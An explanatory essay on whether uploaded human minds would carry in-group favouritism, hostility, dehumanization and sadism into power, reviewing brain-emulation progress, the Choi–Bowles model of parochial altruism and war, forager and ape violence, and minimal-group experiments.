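# In-group bias, hostility and cruelty in human-derived minds, and the case for uploaded humans

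## What is the worry about entrusting the future to uploaded humans?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a person's mind into software. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. If the copy were close enough, the resulting program, called an emulation or upload, would think and act as that person would. By contrast, people build or train a designed mind, or de novo AI, without copying anyone's brain.

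Nobody can upload a person yet, but some people expect software minds to hold most of the power one day and would rather those minds were copies of human beings. An upload would start out with human values, whereas a designed mind might value almost anything. But human nature also includes favouritism towards one's own group, hostility to outsiders, a readiness to see other people as less than human and, at least in some people, a taste for cruelty. An accurate copy of a person might carry all these traits into a position of enormous power.

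### How a brain would become software

*Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describing the basic idea of emulation as taking a particular brain, scanning its structure in detail, and constructing a software model of it. Because the model is based on a particular brain, an emulation is a copy of a specific person, with that person's temper and loyalties as well as their skills.

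*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account, divides uploading into scanning a brain, translating the scans into a model, and running the model on powerful enough hardware. With today's methods, the detailed scan destroys the brain. In the process that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that this map leaves out a good deal, including the exact strength and delay of each connection. Researchers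 therefore also need recordings of activity in living brains to tune the model until its neurons fire as real ones do. The model then needs a simulated or robotic body to give it sensations and carry out its movements.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail, so that it acts as the original would and for the same reasons. A model that matches only the outward behaviour is a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory, or report that there was none.

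A program that moves like an animal is easily mistaken for an upload of one. In the spring of 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and released a video of the virtual insect walking. Two weeks later, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* recounts, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues posted a paper on a virtual animal they had begun work on months earlier. They had connected a simulation of a nematode worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until it walked too, so the walking in Eon's video was poor evidence of a fly's mind. Eon's head of engineering conceded that the company had not made a full copy of a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes a stricter test, which includes whether the program carries the memories or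 connection strengths of one individual, since a program without those is a generic model of a species.

The same test matters more for people, because the debate about motives concerns individuals. A faithful emulation keeps the person's memories, dispositions and emotional responses as they were when the brain was scanned, with nothing deliberately changed. Real copies might be less faithful. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions copies that would be humanlike without being any particular person, and others that could do some human tasks but be alien in other respects.

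As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a whole brain of any species to this standard. Attempts to reproduce the brain activity of even the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons and a completely known wiring diagram, have failed, according to Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* The fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, is the largest animal for which researchers have a basic model of nearly all the brain's neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for a full emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish, and of a few decades for a human. Brain mapping is further along than modelling. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over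 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest brain map so far. Simulations can be much larger if they don't copy an individual brain. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran a model of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, assembled from databases of cell types and connections. A human brain has 86 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of good experimental data rather than of computing power, and estimates that a human project would cost ten billion dollars or more and is at least about a decade away.

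### Why some people would prefer emulations

Much of the background comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he argued that human minds form a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. In a passage that appears in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as different as two people can be but are nearly identical by the standards of all possible minds. An emulation starts inside this cluster, while a designed mind could lie far outside it.

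Sandberg (2011), in the mailing-list post *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, gave a more practical version. To make a safe designed mind, its makers would have to work out which motives stay safe in situations nobody has thought of, then build those motives in correctly while competitors pressed them to hurry. An emulation comes with human-like motives by default, which Sandberg thought messy and unreliable but "a fairly known factor". He was replying to Richard Loosemore, who had concluded the opposite, that designers might be able to control what a designed mind wants but nobody could control the motives of an unmodified upload.

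Bostrom agreed that emulations would be more likely to have human-like motives than, say, to care about nothing except paperclips, but added, "Depending on one's views on human nature, this might or might not be reassuring." This makes part of the dispute a matter of psychology rather than engineering. Whether readers are reassured depends on whether they think first of nurses and rescue crews or of massacres, but neither reaction shows how common the bad traits are, how strong they are, or whether they would survive copying.

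### Four traits that are easy to run together

Psychologists use "in-group" for the people someone counts as part of their own group, and "out-group" for the people they count as outside it. The group may be a nation, a church, a football club or a company department.

- In-group favouritism is giving more help, trust or resources to insiders than to outsiders. A manager with two equally good applicants hires the one who went to the manager's old school.
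- Out-group hostility is a willingness to make outsiders worse off even where insiders gain nothing. A football supporter scratches a parked car because it has the rival club's sticker in the window.
- Dehumanization is regarding or describing people as less than fully human. A landlord calls the tenants from one country vermin.
- Sadism is a lasting tendency to enjoy causing or watching others' suffering. A pupil keeps tormenting a classmate because the crying is fun, and years later does much the same to strangers online.

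All four can occur in the same atrocity, but they are distinct and can easily occur separately in ordinary life. The manager may favour old schoolmates for an entire career without wishing the other applicants any harm. People can hate an enemy whom they see as fully human, and revenge often seems to require a victim who understands what is happening and why. An official can treat families as freight without enjoying it. A sadist need not care about groups, and may pick on a younger brother.

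Favouritism, hostility, dehumanization and sadism would do different kinds of damage in a powerful emulation. Favouritism would leave outsiders with a smaller share of resources, though that share might still be decent if there were plenty for everyone. Hostility would give the emulation a reason to reduce their share even if its own side gained nothing. Dehumanization might remove a restraint on harming people without supplying a motive to do so. Sadism would make the emulation want to cause suffering, and abundance would not protect anyone from that.

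A single verdict on "human nature" would also hide differences in whether each trait could or should be kept out of uploads. Choosing carefully whom to scan might keep out a trait that only a few people have, but not one that nearly everyone has. And people may not want to remove favouritism altogether. Most would think something was missing in a parent who cared no more for their own child than for any other, and attachments like a parent's to their child are among the human values that supporters of emulation hope to preserve.

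### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the worry runs like this:

1. Human beings have these traits.
2. A faithful emulation of a human being keeps them.
3. Power and scale would make them more harmful than they are in ordinary people.
4. So the case for entrusting the future to uploaded humans is weaker than it would be if emulations carried only the better parts of human nature.

Hardly anyone would deny the first step, so the useful evidence concerns how common and how strong each trait is. For hostility, experiments could support the step by showing that people in many societies will give up their own money to make outsiders poorer, with no benefit to their own side. The step would be weaker if people nearly always chose to help insiders without hurting anyone when they could, because much apparent hostility would then be favouritism under competition. For dehumanization, researchers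 would have to show that seeing people as less than human leads to harm and is not just an excuse people find afterwards. For sadism, the case depends mostly on how common and how strong the trait is, because a tendency in one person in fifty is a different problem from a mild tendency in half the population.

The second step looks true by definition, since a copy that had lost the original's dispositions would not be faithful, but it is uncertain what those dispositions are. Evidence that a person's cruelty stays much the same over decades and in changing circumstances would suggest that the scan captures it, while evidence that hostility fades once two groups stop competing would suggest that a good part of it depends on the situation, which the scan doesn't record. Even then, the emulation would still be prone to hostility if rivalry returned, so anyone who rejects this step has to show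 that the triggers would not recur. Zanichelli and colleagues include body-wide signals such as hormones among the things an embodied emulation must receive, and note that most present models still omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond. An emulation without it might be less aggressive than the original, but it might equally be less kind, and if it were unfaithful, the reason for preferring emulations in the first place would be lost.

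Software is easy to copy. Sandberg expected emulations to gain brainpower mainly by running faster or in more copies, and his caveats included the possibility of vast numbers of copies of one individual and of clans of copies acting together. One person's grudge could then become the attitude of a population. The number of lives affected could be enormous. Bostrom estimated that, if the observable universe holds no other civilizations, its resources could support at least 10^58 emulated human lives of a hundred subjective years each. Evidence that people treat others worse once they have power over them, especially when nobody can hold them to account, would support the third step. If power mostly amplifies whatever a person was like before, the step would depend on who gets uploaded. The step would fail if emulations were so secure and well supplied that they had little cause for hostility,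 or if many different emulations kept one another in check.

The last step is to compare uploads with the alternative, which depends on what designed minds would be like as well as on human psychology. If engineers could build minds that had no taste for cruelty and were otherwise reliably decent, human in-group bias, hostility and cruelty would count heavily against uploads. If designed minds turned out to be indifferent to human life, or learned the same traits from human behaviour, an upload with ordinary human faults might still be the better choice. Sandberg's defence of emulations relied on societies' long experience of getting unfriendly humans to live and work together, and on the expectation that emulations, unlike a single dominant AI, would remain open to policing and other social pressure. It did not assume that people are nice. Evidence of human cruelty therefore does more damage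 to the hope that emulations would be good because they are human than to Sandberg's claim that they would be governable. That claim fails only if power or copying puts emulations beyond those constraints.

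## Did war select for loyalty to insiders and hostility to outsiders?

In war, people risk their lives for their own side and try to kill people on the other. Charles Darwin thought such conflict might have helped make humans cooperative, because groups whose members were loyal to one another would have outlasted less loyal groups. If so, war could have produced both the loyalty that supporters of uploading hope to preserve and the hostility that worries their critics, and it might be hard to find loyal people who are not also hostile.

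In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles turned this idea into a computer model. They define altruism as benefiting members of one's own group at a cost to oneself, and parochialism as hostility towards people outside it. They call the combination parochial altruism. Their example is an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people could pay to punish someone for being stingy to a third person. Participants gave more to members of their own language group. When the victim was from their own group, they also punished outsiders more heavily than insiders for the same behaviour.

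Altruism towards insiders and hostility to outsiders are both puzzling in evolutionary terms. Altruists give things away, and hostile people risk death and lose the chance to trade with their neighbours or get help from them in a bad year. Natural selection ought to remove traits that leave their owners worse off than everyone else.

### Four inherited types

Each person in the model inherits one trait that makes them altruistic or not and another that makes them parochial or tolerant. This gives four types of people, who fare differently when their group meets another peacefully.

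| Type | Behaviour | Payoff after a peaceful meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Helps the group, is hostile to outsiders, fights in wars | bA − c |
| Tolerant altruist | Helps the group, gets on with outsiders | bA − c + gnT |
| Parochial non-altruist | Does not help, is hostile to outsiders, will not fight | bA |
| Tolerant non-altruist | Does not help, gets on with outsiders | bA + gnT |

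Here A is the share of altruists in the person's own group, T is the share of tolerant people in the other group, and n is the size of a group, which Choi and Bowles set at 26 adults of one generation. An altruist gives up c = 0.01 to produce something worth b = 0.02, such as useful information or a store of food, which the whole group shares equally. If everyone contributes, everyone comes out 0.01 ahead. But each contributor gets back only one twenty-sixth of what they produce, less than 0.001, so any individual does better by contributing nothing.

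Hostility, like altruism, lowers a person's payoff. A tolerant person gains g, or 0.001, from each tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if all 26 are tolerant. A parochial person gains none of this, so when the whole other group is tolerant, hostility lowers a person's payoff more than altruism does.

People become parents in proportion to their share of the group's payoffs, so tolerant non-altruists tend to have the most children. A child takes each trait at random from one parent or the other, so inheritance doesn't tie altruism to hostility. A parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist are equally likely to have a child of any of the four types. In each generation a quarter of every group moves elsewhere, which reduces the differences between groups. Generous groups don't grow faster, because Choi and Bowles hold group size fixed unless a group takes over another's land. Under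 these rules, and without war, selection inside each group would steadily eliminate altruists and parochials alike.

### How war can reverse the result

In every generation each group also meets one other group. Call the two groups i and j, and write Tᵢ and Tⱼ for their tolerant shares. Write Fᵢ and Fⱼ for their shares of parochial altruists, who are the only people willing to fight, and Δ for the difference Fᵢ − Fⱼ. If i is the group with more fighters, the chances are:

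- that the meeting is hostile: 1 − Tᵢ × Tⱼ
- that a hostile meeting turns into war: |Δ|
- that group i wins the war: ½ + ½Δ

In Choi and Bowles's simulation, a few parochial people can spoil relations between groups. If only a tenth of each group is parochial, the chance of a hostile meeting is 19%. War also requires a mismatch in strength, because Choi and Bowles assume that evenly matched groups avoid fights that would harm both sides, as other primates do. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) sets out the simulation step by step and shows that the stronger group either wins a war or draws.

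War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides, even if it ends in a draw. If one side wins, a fraction of the losing group's survivors equal to 2.5 times |Δ| also dies. Children of the winners then fill the empty places.

Suppose that 60% of group i and 30% of group j are parochial altruists, and that everyone else is tolerant. The tolerant shares are 0.4 and 0.7, so the chance of hostility is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 0.72. A hostile meeting leads to war with probability 0.30, the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. In a war, group i wins with probability 0.65 and otherwise draws. About two of i's fighters and one of j's die. If i wins, 75% of the remaining members of group j also die, roughly 19 of 25 people, and children from group i take over most of j's land. More than half of those children's potential parents are parochial altruists.

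Multiplying the three probabilities gives group i about a one-in-seven chance of conquering j at each meeting. Most meetings change little, but a conquest replaces most of a population at once. Under the formula, everybody on the losing side would die if the gap were 40 percentage points.

Choi and Bowles found that fighting was not in a parochial altruist's own interest, even though fighters also benefit if their group wins. On average, a parochial altruist would leave more descendants by switching to another type, even allowing for the greater risk of defeat. The type can still spread because wars break out between unequal groups and the groups with more parochial altruists win, so each fighter's sacrifice mostly helps other people of the same type.

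Choi and Bowles ran the simulation with 20 groups for 50,000 generations, starting with only tolerant non-altruists. The population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 15% of people were altruists, about 15% were parochial, 4% were both, and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, about 85% were altruists, about 85% were parochial, two-thirds were both, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Chance events occasionally tipped the population from one condition to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

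In the model's warlike periods, 3.6% of the population died in war in each generation. Bowles had earlier estimated from archaeological and ethnographic evidence that the real figure for early humans was more than three times as high, so the model doesn't depend on an implausible amount of killing. Larger groups or more migration reduce the number of parochial altruists in the model, while heavier civilian losses increase it. Because the same rules and settings produce both warlike and peaceful periods, the model can't be used to determine whether human ancestors spent more of their time at war or at peace.

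### Do warriors need to be altruists?

Choi and Bowles had no evidence that genes for altruism or parochialism of this kind exist. They claimed only that a warlike predisposition, if there is one, could have evolved alongside altruism and war. In *Parochial Altruism*, an editorial introducing ten studies of the theory, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) accept that the argument is logically consistent. They call the evidence mixed for its assumptions about how frequent and brutal early conflicts were and how people fought them.

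Rusch (2014), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, warns that models of this kind may give fighters direct benefits that are easy to overlook, and may unintentionally make the members of a group close relatives. Choi and Bowles had tried to exclude family favouritism by making both mating and migration random. But after a conquest, the winners' children fill most of the places in the losing group, so many of its members share recent ancestors. Fighting for such a group would partly be fighting for relatives, which biologists can explain much more easily than sacrifice for strangers.

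Julián García and Jeroen van den Bergh published another model of parochial altruism in 2011. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, Silva and Mace (2015) class both models among those in which helpful traits spread because groups that have them defeat groups that don't. Because the models share this starting point, the second adds to the case that parochial altruism could evolve through competition between groups, but it can't establish that early humans competed in the way required.

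Experiments on living people offer a partial check. Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism*, reasoned that if selection between groups had shaped human psychology, people should help insiders unconditionally and attack outsiders without provocation or hope of gain, even when they lose by it. The most helpful people should also tend to be the most aggressive. Laboratory studies gave no support to unconditional helping, mostly counted against such attacks, and gave mixed results on whether helpfulness and aggression go together. However, Rusch and colleagues report one experiment in which players harmed a defenceless group without provocation, although they could have helped their own side just as well without doing so. These experiments can't settle what happened in the Pleistocene, but they make it harder to cite modern behaviour as evidence of the process that Choi and Bowles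 described.

A more basic difficulty is that much small-scale fighting doesn't seem to require self-sacrifice. *The evolution of peace* (Glowacki 2024) describes the usual pattern in societies without central government. One or two people, usually young men, talk some others into a raid, often without the wider group knowing. They ambush one or two victims who are fetching water or leaving the village in the morning, and then go home. The risk to the attackers is very low. Among the Waorani, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, nobody could remember a raider being killed or even badly hurt by the Waorani he attacked. Such raids are far less dangerous for the attackers than a war in which 14% of the fighters on both sides die.

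Raiders may also gain personal rewards such as status, loot, captives or revenge. In the few societies where researchers have measured it, warriors seem to have been more likely to marry and have children. Some old men remembered raiding as exciting. If fighting usually benefited the individual, natural selection could have favoured it even without altruism. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* treats foragers' raids as coordinated attacks by men pursuing their own reproductive interests.

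In support of Choi and Bowles, foragers did sometimes fight pitched battles, which would test courage and solidarity. One battle between two coalitions of Aboriginal Australians involved around 700 people. But Glowacki associates battles mainly with larger and more complex societies, so they may be poor evidence of how small bands like those in the simulation fought.

The two explanations imply different kinds of people. If Choi and Bowles are right, war produced people who were loyal enough to die for their group and hostile enough to start fights that didn't benefit them personally. If raiding was mostly opportunism, it favoured people who attacked when the victims were few, the risk was small and the loot was worth having. They might be no more loyal than anyone else and much easier to deter.

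### How common was early war?

War could have shaped inherited behaviour only if it was common among foragers for many generations before farming began. In 2009 Bowles used archaeological evidence on causes of death and reports on more recent hunter-gatherers to calculate that fighting between groups had killed enough people for quite costly forms of altruism to spread. But in 2013 the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined lethal incidents in 21 mobile forager societies and found that only a minority counted as war. Most were accidents, executions within a group, or quarrels between individuals or families, and lone attackers committed more than half of the killings.

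These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fry and Söderberg counted incidents, whereas Bowles's argument depends on the share of people who died, and one massacre can kill more people than a dozen quarrels. But a high death rate would not by itself support the Choi–Bowles model, in which parochial altruism spreads mainly when the winners wipe out much of another group and settle its land with their own children. Raids that kill two people and take no land don't do this, even if they are frequent.

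Recent foragers are also a problematic sample. Glowacki argues that many of the best-known peaceful societies are peaceful because they are isolated or because stronger neighbours dominate them. About 500 miles of barren coast separated the Copper Inuit of the Canadian Arctic from the nearest other people. The Semai of Malaysia, whom scholars regularly cite as nonviolent towards outsiders, live among militarily stronger farmers and teach their children to fear strangers. One Semai man told an anthropologist that if his people had weapons they would drive the Malays off their land, and mimed aiming a rifle. We therefore can't safely infer that a people is peaceful by nature from a record of peace, though these cases don't show that the Semai are secretly warlike.

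The archaeological record doesn't settle the matter. *Intergroup conflicts in human evolution* (Nakao, Tamura and Nakagawa, 2022) presents prehistoric Japan, Mesolithic Europe and the Pacific period in North America as counterexamples to the parochial altruism model, and concludes that the model's assumptions and settings don't fit the data. Hugo Meijer reviewed remains from Africa, Eurasia, Australia and the Americas and found that relations between groups varied greatly by time and region, with neither relentless war nor unbroken peace, according to Lancaster University's *CWD Researcher publishes groundbreaking article on the origins of war*. Another review, *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024), similarly concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming and settled life.

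Peace may be harder to explain than war, because a few people can start a war, while peace requires nearly everyone to hold back. Glowacki defines peace as a continuing relationship in which groups deal with each other harmoniously, rarely use violence, and don't depend on threats to maintain this. He thinks groups have cooperated for at least 300,000 years, but that the institutions needed for lasting peace, such as accepted ways of settling disputes, appeared only within the last 100,000. The journal published 30 commentaries with his article. In his reply (2024), Glowacki describes them as largely sympathetic, although many commentators thought peace had older origins.

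Imada and Mifune, in *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, objected that Glowacki's analysis of raiding as a strategic game left out the option of doing nothing. That is a large omission if, as they argue from experiments, people are neutral towards other groups unless something sets them against each other. Another reply, *The roots of peace* (2024), notes that other animals also gather peacefully when food or territory isn't worth defending. Both replies emphasise the conditions that make fighting worthwhile rather than an inborn urge to fight.

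### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees are the usual evidence that lethal conflict between groups is older than humanity. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, including inferred and suspected ones, and one suspected killing by bonobos. About two-thirds of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on members of other communities. The attackers typically outnumbered the victim by about eight to one, and Glowacki notes little sign that they were ever seriously injured.

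Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. At Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck found in 2023 that unrelated bonobos from different groups groomed one another, shared food and formed alliances. But bonobo groups also fight. Of 92 meetings between groups that researchers recorded in the same reserve, 34% included physical aggression and 15% left at least one bonobo injured. At another site, LuiKotale, 47% of meetings involved large-scale fights between coalitions. The main differences are that chimpanzees kill members of other groups and that bonobo groups can also get along.

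Chimpanzees kill their neighbours, while bonobos squabble and share food with theirs, so the behaviour of these two close relatives alone can't tell us how our common ancestor behaved. Chimpanzee raids show that apes can practise lethal group violence without language, ideology or weapons. They are weaker evidence that war made humans altruistic, since eight chimpanzees attacking one take very little risk on anyone's behalf. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review of how rivalry between groups affects chimpanzees, also mentions competing explanations of human cooperation that don't involve war, such as shared childcare and the demands of finding food.

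### Hostility as something people learn

*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now consider the biological interpretation of the Choi–Bowles model implausible. Critics objected chiefly to the extra assumptions Choi and Bowles needed to fit the model to genetic evolution over thousands of years. Those objections don't apply to a cultural interpretation, in which the same basic model describes how people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations.

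On the cultural reading, loyalty and hostility spread through teaching and imitation as well as from parent to child. Children might pick up a feud from their grandparents, or young men might copy admired warriors. Conquest can still spread the winners' habits, but the losers need not die, because they or their children can adopt the winners' customs. Choi and Bowles wrote that anyone drawing conclusions about present-day behaviour would have to add cultural learning to their model, because there is ample evidence that teaching, chance experiences and other parts of upbringing can redirect or even override human parochialism.

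If conflict works in this way, people who live through it should become both more generous to their own group and more parochial. Böhm and colleagues tested both predictions among the Nyangatom, herders in Ethiopia who fight deadly cross-border conflicts with neighbouring peoples. Those living near hostile groups valued other Nyangatom's welfare more highly than those living several days' walk away, but were no more parochial. Among Americans, the same people were slightly more parochial towards a rival group when they saw the conflict as more intense, but their general generosity hardly changed. Since the researchers couldn't assign anyone to live through a war, these comparisons can't prove what caused the differences. Still, generosity and parochialism didn't rise together in either population. The American result is a particular problem for the original model, in which a person is either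 tolerant of all other groups or parochial towards all of them.

Conflict doesn't always bring people on the same side together, either. Silva and Mace measured charitable giving in Northern Ireland before, during and after sectarian riots. During the riots, people gave less to neutral causes, to the other community and to institutions on their own side. Böhm and colleagues regard the link between conflict and helpfulness towards insiders as fairly well established, so this result may be an exception, but it suggests that violence can make people more cautious or withdrawn as well as more loyal.

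### What an origin in war would imply about people now

Our ancestors' behaviour has some implications for human nature today, but fewer than people tend to think. Glowacki observes in *The controversial origins of war and peace* (2024) that many people assume these implications are important, which is partly why the argument about early war is heated.

Evolutionary history might explain why a disposition is widespread, but that doesn't make it universal. Even in the warlike condition of the Choi–Bowles model, a third of the population are not parochial altruists. Pisor and Ross (2023), in *Parochial altruism*, find that among real people the combination of favouritism and hostility also differs greatly between individuals, situations and groups. Studying a particular person is therefore a better way to learn how hostile they are than studying their evolutionary history. That history doesn't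 reveal what the person wants, either. A disposition may have spread because it helped groups win land, while the people who had it were thinking about a murdered brother or about impressing their friends.

Whether people act on inherited tendencies may also depend on their circumstances. *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, by Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham, describes war as the result of several evolved psychological mechanisms that respond to circumstances, including xenophobia and parochial altruism, rather than a single instinct. A person could have these mechanisms and never hurt anyone because the circumstances never arose. A peaceful life is therefore weak evidence about how that person, or a faithful copy, would behave towards a defenceless group with something worth taking.

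Hostility can matter a great deal even if people learn it. An adult who has hated a neighbouring people since childhood carries that hatred in the brain, and a faithful emulation would have it too, whether it came from genes or from a grandfather's stories. Twin studies try to measure how much genes contribute to the differences between people. That is a separate question from why a trait evolved, and we could answer both without knowing how easily an adult can change.

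The dispute over origins matters most because it bears on whether loyalty and hostility occur together. If war had bred both traits together and nothing else explained either one, choosing loyal people to upload might mean choosing hostile ones. The evidence for such a link is poor. In one of the studies that Rusch and colleagues introduced, people's general cooperativeness did not predict how much they favoured insiders, and the two tendencies were associated with different personality traits. There is no strong evolutionary reason to expect a search for people who are generous but not partisan to fail.

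## Do people want to harm outsiders, or only to favour insiders?

A mayor might send the town's rubbish to a dump beside a neighbouring village without wishing the villagers any harm. That mayor would happily use another site if it cost the same, whereas a mayor who picked the dump to make the villagers miserable would refuse. The villagers have to live with the smell in both cases, but a harmless alternative protects them only if the mayor isn't hostile to them.

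To separate favouritism from hostility, Böhm and colleagues describe a person's preferences with a simple formula:

u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

Here u is how good an outcome is from the person's point of view, x is what the person gets, xᵢ is what a member of their group gets, and xₒ is what an outsider gets. The numbers α and γ are the weights they put on an insider's payoff and an outsider's payoff, compared with their own. If α is 0.5, a pound for an insider matters as much to them as 50 pence for themselves.

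Someone whose γ equals their α is impartial between the groups. If γ is below α, they favour insiders but may still care about outsiders. At γ = 0 they are indifferent to outsiders, and below 0 they are hostile, because they count an outsider's loss as a gain.

Suppose an act takes 2 from the actor and 10 from an outsider, and gives an insider 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the actor's total is −2 + 5 − 2 = 1, so they do it. With γ = 0.4, the total is −2 + 5 − 4 = −1, so they refuse. People can therefore harm outsiders whose welfare they value. The table compares this act with a harmless one that also takes 2 from the actor and gives an insider 10, but does not affect the outsider. For someone with α = 0.5, the harmless act is worth 3 whatever γ is.

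| γ | Attitude to outsiders | Value of the harmful act | If only the harmful act is possible | If both acts are possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cares as much as about insiders | −2 | Refuses | Chooses the harmless act |
| 0.4 | Cares slightly less | −1 | Refuses | Chooses the harmless act |
| 0.2 | Cares much less | 1 | Does it | Chooses the harmless act |
| 0 | Indifferent | 3 | Does it | Has no preference |
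| −0.2 | Hostile | 5 | Does it | Chooses the harmful act |

Anyone with a γ below 0.3 will hurt the outsider if there is no other way to help, so we can infer little about someone's motive from seeing them do harm. Greater love for insiders can have the same effect as less concern for outsiders. The person with γ = 0.4 would go ahead if their α rose from 0.5 to 0.8, since the total would then be −2 + 8 − 4 = 2.

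### Groups with nothing behind them

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues tested whether people would favour a group that had no history, no shared interests and no contact between its members (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, *Minimal Group Effect*). Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers privately told each participant which group they were in, claiming that the groups were based on their answers, but had assigned them at random. Nobody knew which group anyone else was in. Participants then divided money between anonymous people and consistently favoured their own group, even when another division would have paid out more in total.

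That result shows favouritism but not necessarily hostility. If a participant can give either 11 to each person or 12 to an insider and 5 to an outsider, choosing 12 and 5 lowers the total, but the participant may only want the extra 1 for the insider. That motive would not explain choosing 10 and 5 over 12 and 11, because the insider also gets less and the only gain is a wider gap. Tajfel's options included sacrifices of this sort. If people mainly wanted to hurt outsiders, we might also expect them to discriminate at least as much with fines as with money. Some experiments have found less discrimination with fines, but others have found no difference.

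Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,850 people. They formed groups with a colour-identification task, then had each participant compete with someone from the other group for a bonus. In 58 decisions, participants could keep as much as possible or give up a little so that another person got considerably more. The odds of choosing the generous option were 4.57 times as high when the other person was an insider. At that ratio, someone who was generous to outsiders one time in five would be generous to insiders slightly more than half the time. Favouritism appeared in every country, but its size varied a good deal. Some of it may have come from rivalry rather than from the group label alone, since everyone had just competed with an outsider.

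People may discriminate even without group labels. Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey kept the arbitrary choices and coin flips of the older experiments but did not divide anyone into groups, as Ramsey explains in *Group bias and discrimination*. According to Open Forum's *Heads or tails we hate you*, differences between individuals were enough to produce discrimination. In the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual random differences* (2025), Ramsey suggests that noticing a difference often triggers a conflict signal in the brain and negative emotions, while noticing a similarity may feel good. If so, some of what psychologists have taken for group loyalty could be a liking for people who resemble oneself.

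Even so, people discriminate more in some minimal groups than in others. A 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton found that the bias grew when participants believed they had chosen their group or shared a common fate with it, and when researchers emphasised loyalty or competition. It shrank when researchers emphasised equality. Most of the participants in this research have been white, middle-class university students. The Psychological Science Accelerator's planned study, *PSA008*, would test more than 200 people in each of more than 50 countries. It would compare how much people favour a meaningless group with how much they favour a first cousin and a compatriot.

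### A small bias found almost everywhere

In 2014 Balliet, Wu and De Dreu combined two decades of experiments in which people could cooperate with insiders or outsiders. On average, people cooperated more with insiders, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32), which is a small to medium effect. If we picked one decision about an insider and one about an outsider at random, the insider would get the more generous treatment about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

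The size of the bias depended on the game. It was only d = 0.19 in dictator games, where one person divides some money and the other has no say, but d = 0.42 in games where each person's payoff depended on what the other did. The bias was also stronger when both people knew each other's group and when they chose simultaneously.

Researchers can test for hostility by comparing how people treat outsiders with how they treat strangers whose group is not revealed. Treating outsiders worse would suggest hostility. *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2014 meta-analysis and *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Angelo Romano and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that people withhold cooperation from unidentified strangers just as often as from outsiders. People therefore seem to treat insiders better than strangers,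 but not to treat outsiders worse.

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) is a later study and the broadest test so far, with 18,411 participants. Each made 12 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, with a different partner every time. Participants had 10 units of money, each worth two and a half minutes' average pay in their country, and could keep them or pass any number to the partner, who received double. The partner could do the same. If both passed on everything, each would end up with 20 units instead of 10, but each would earn more by keeping their own units, whatever the other did.

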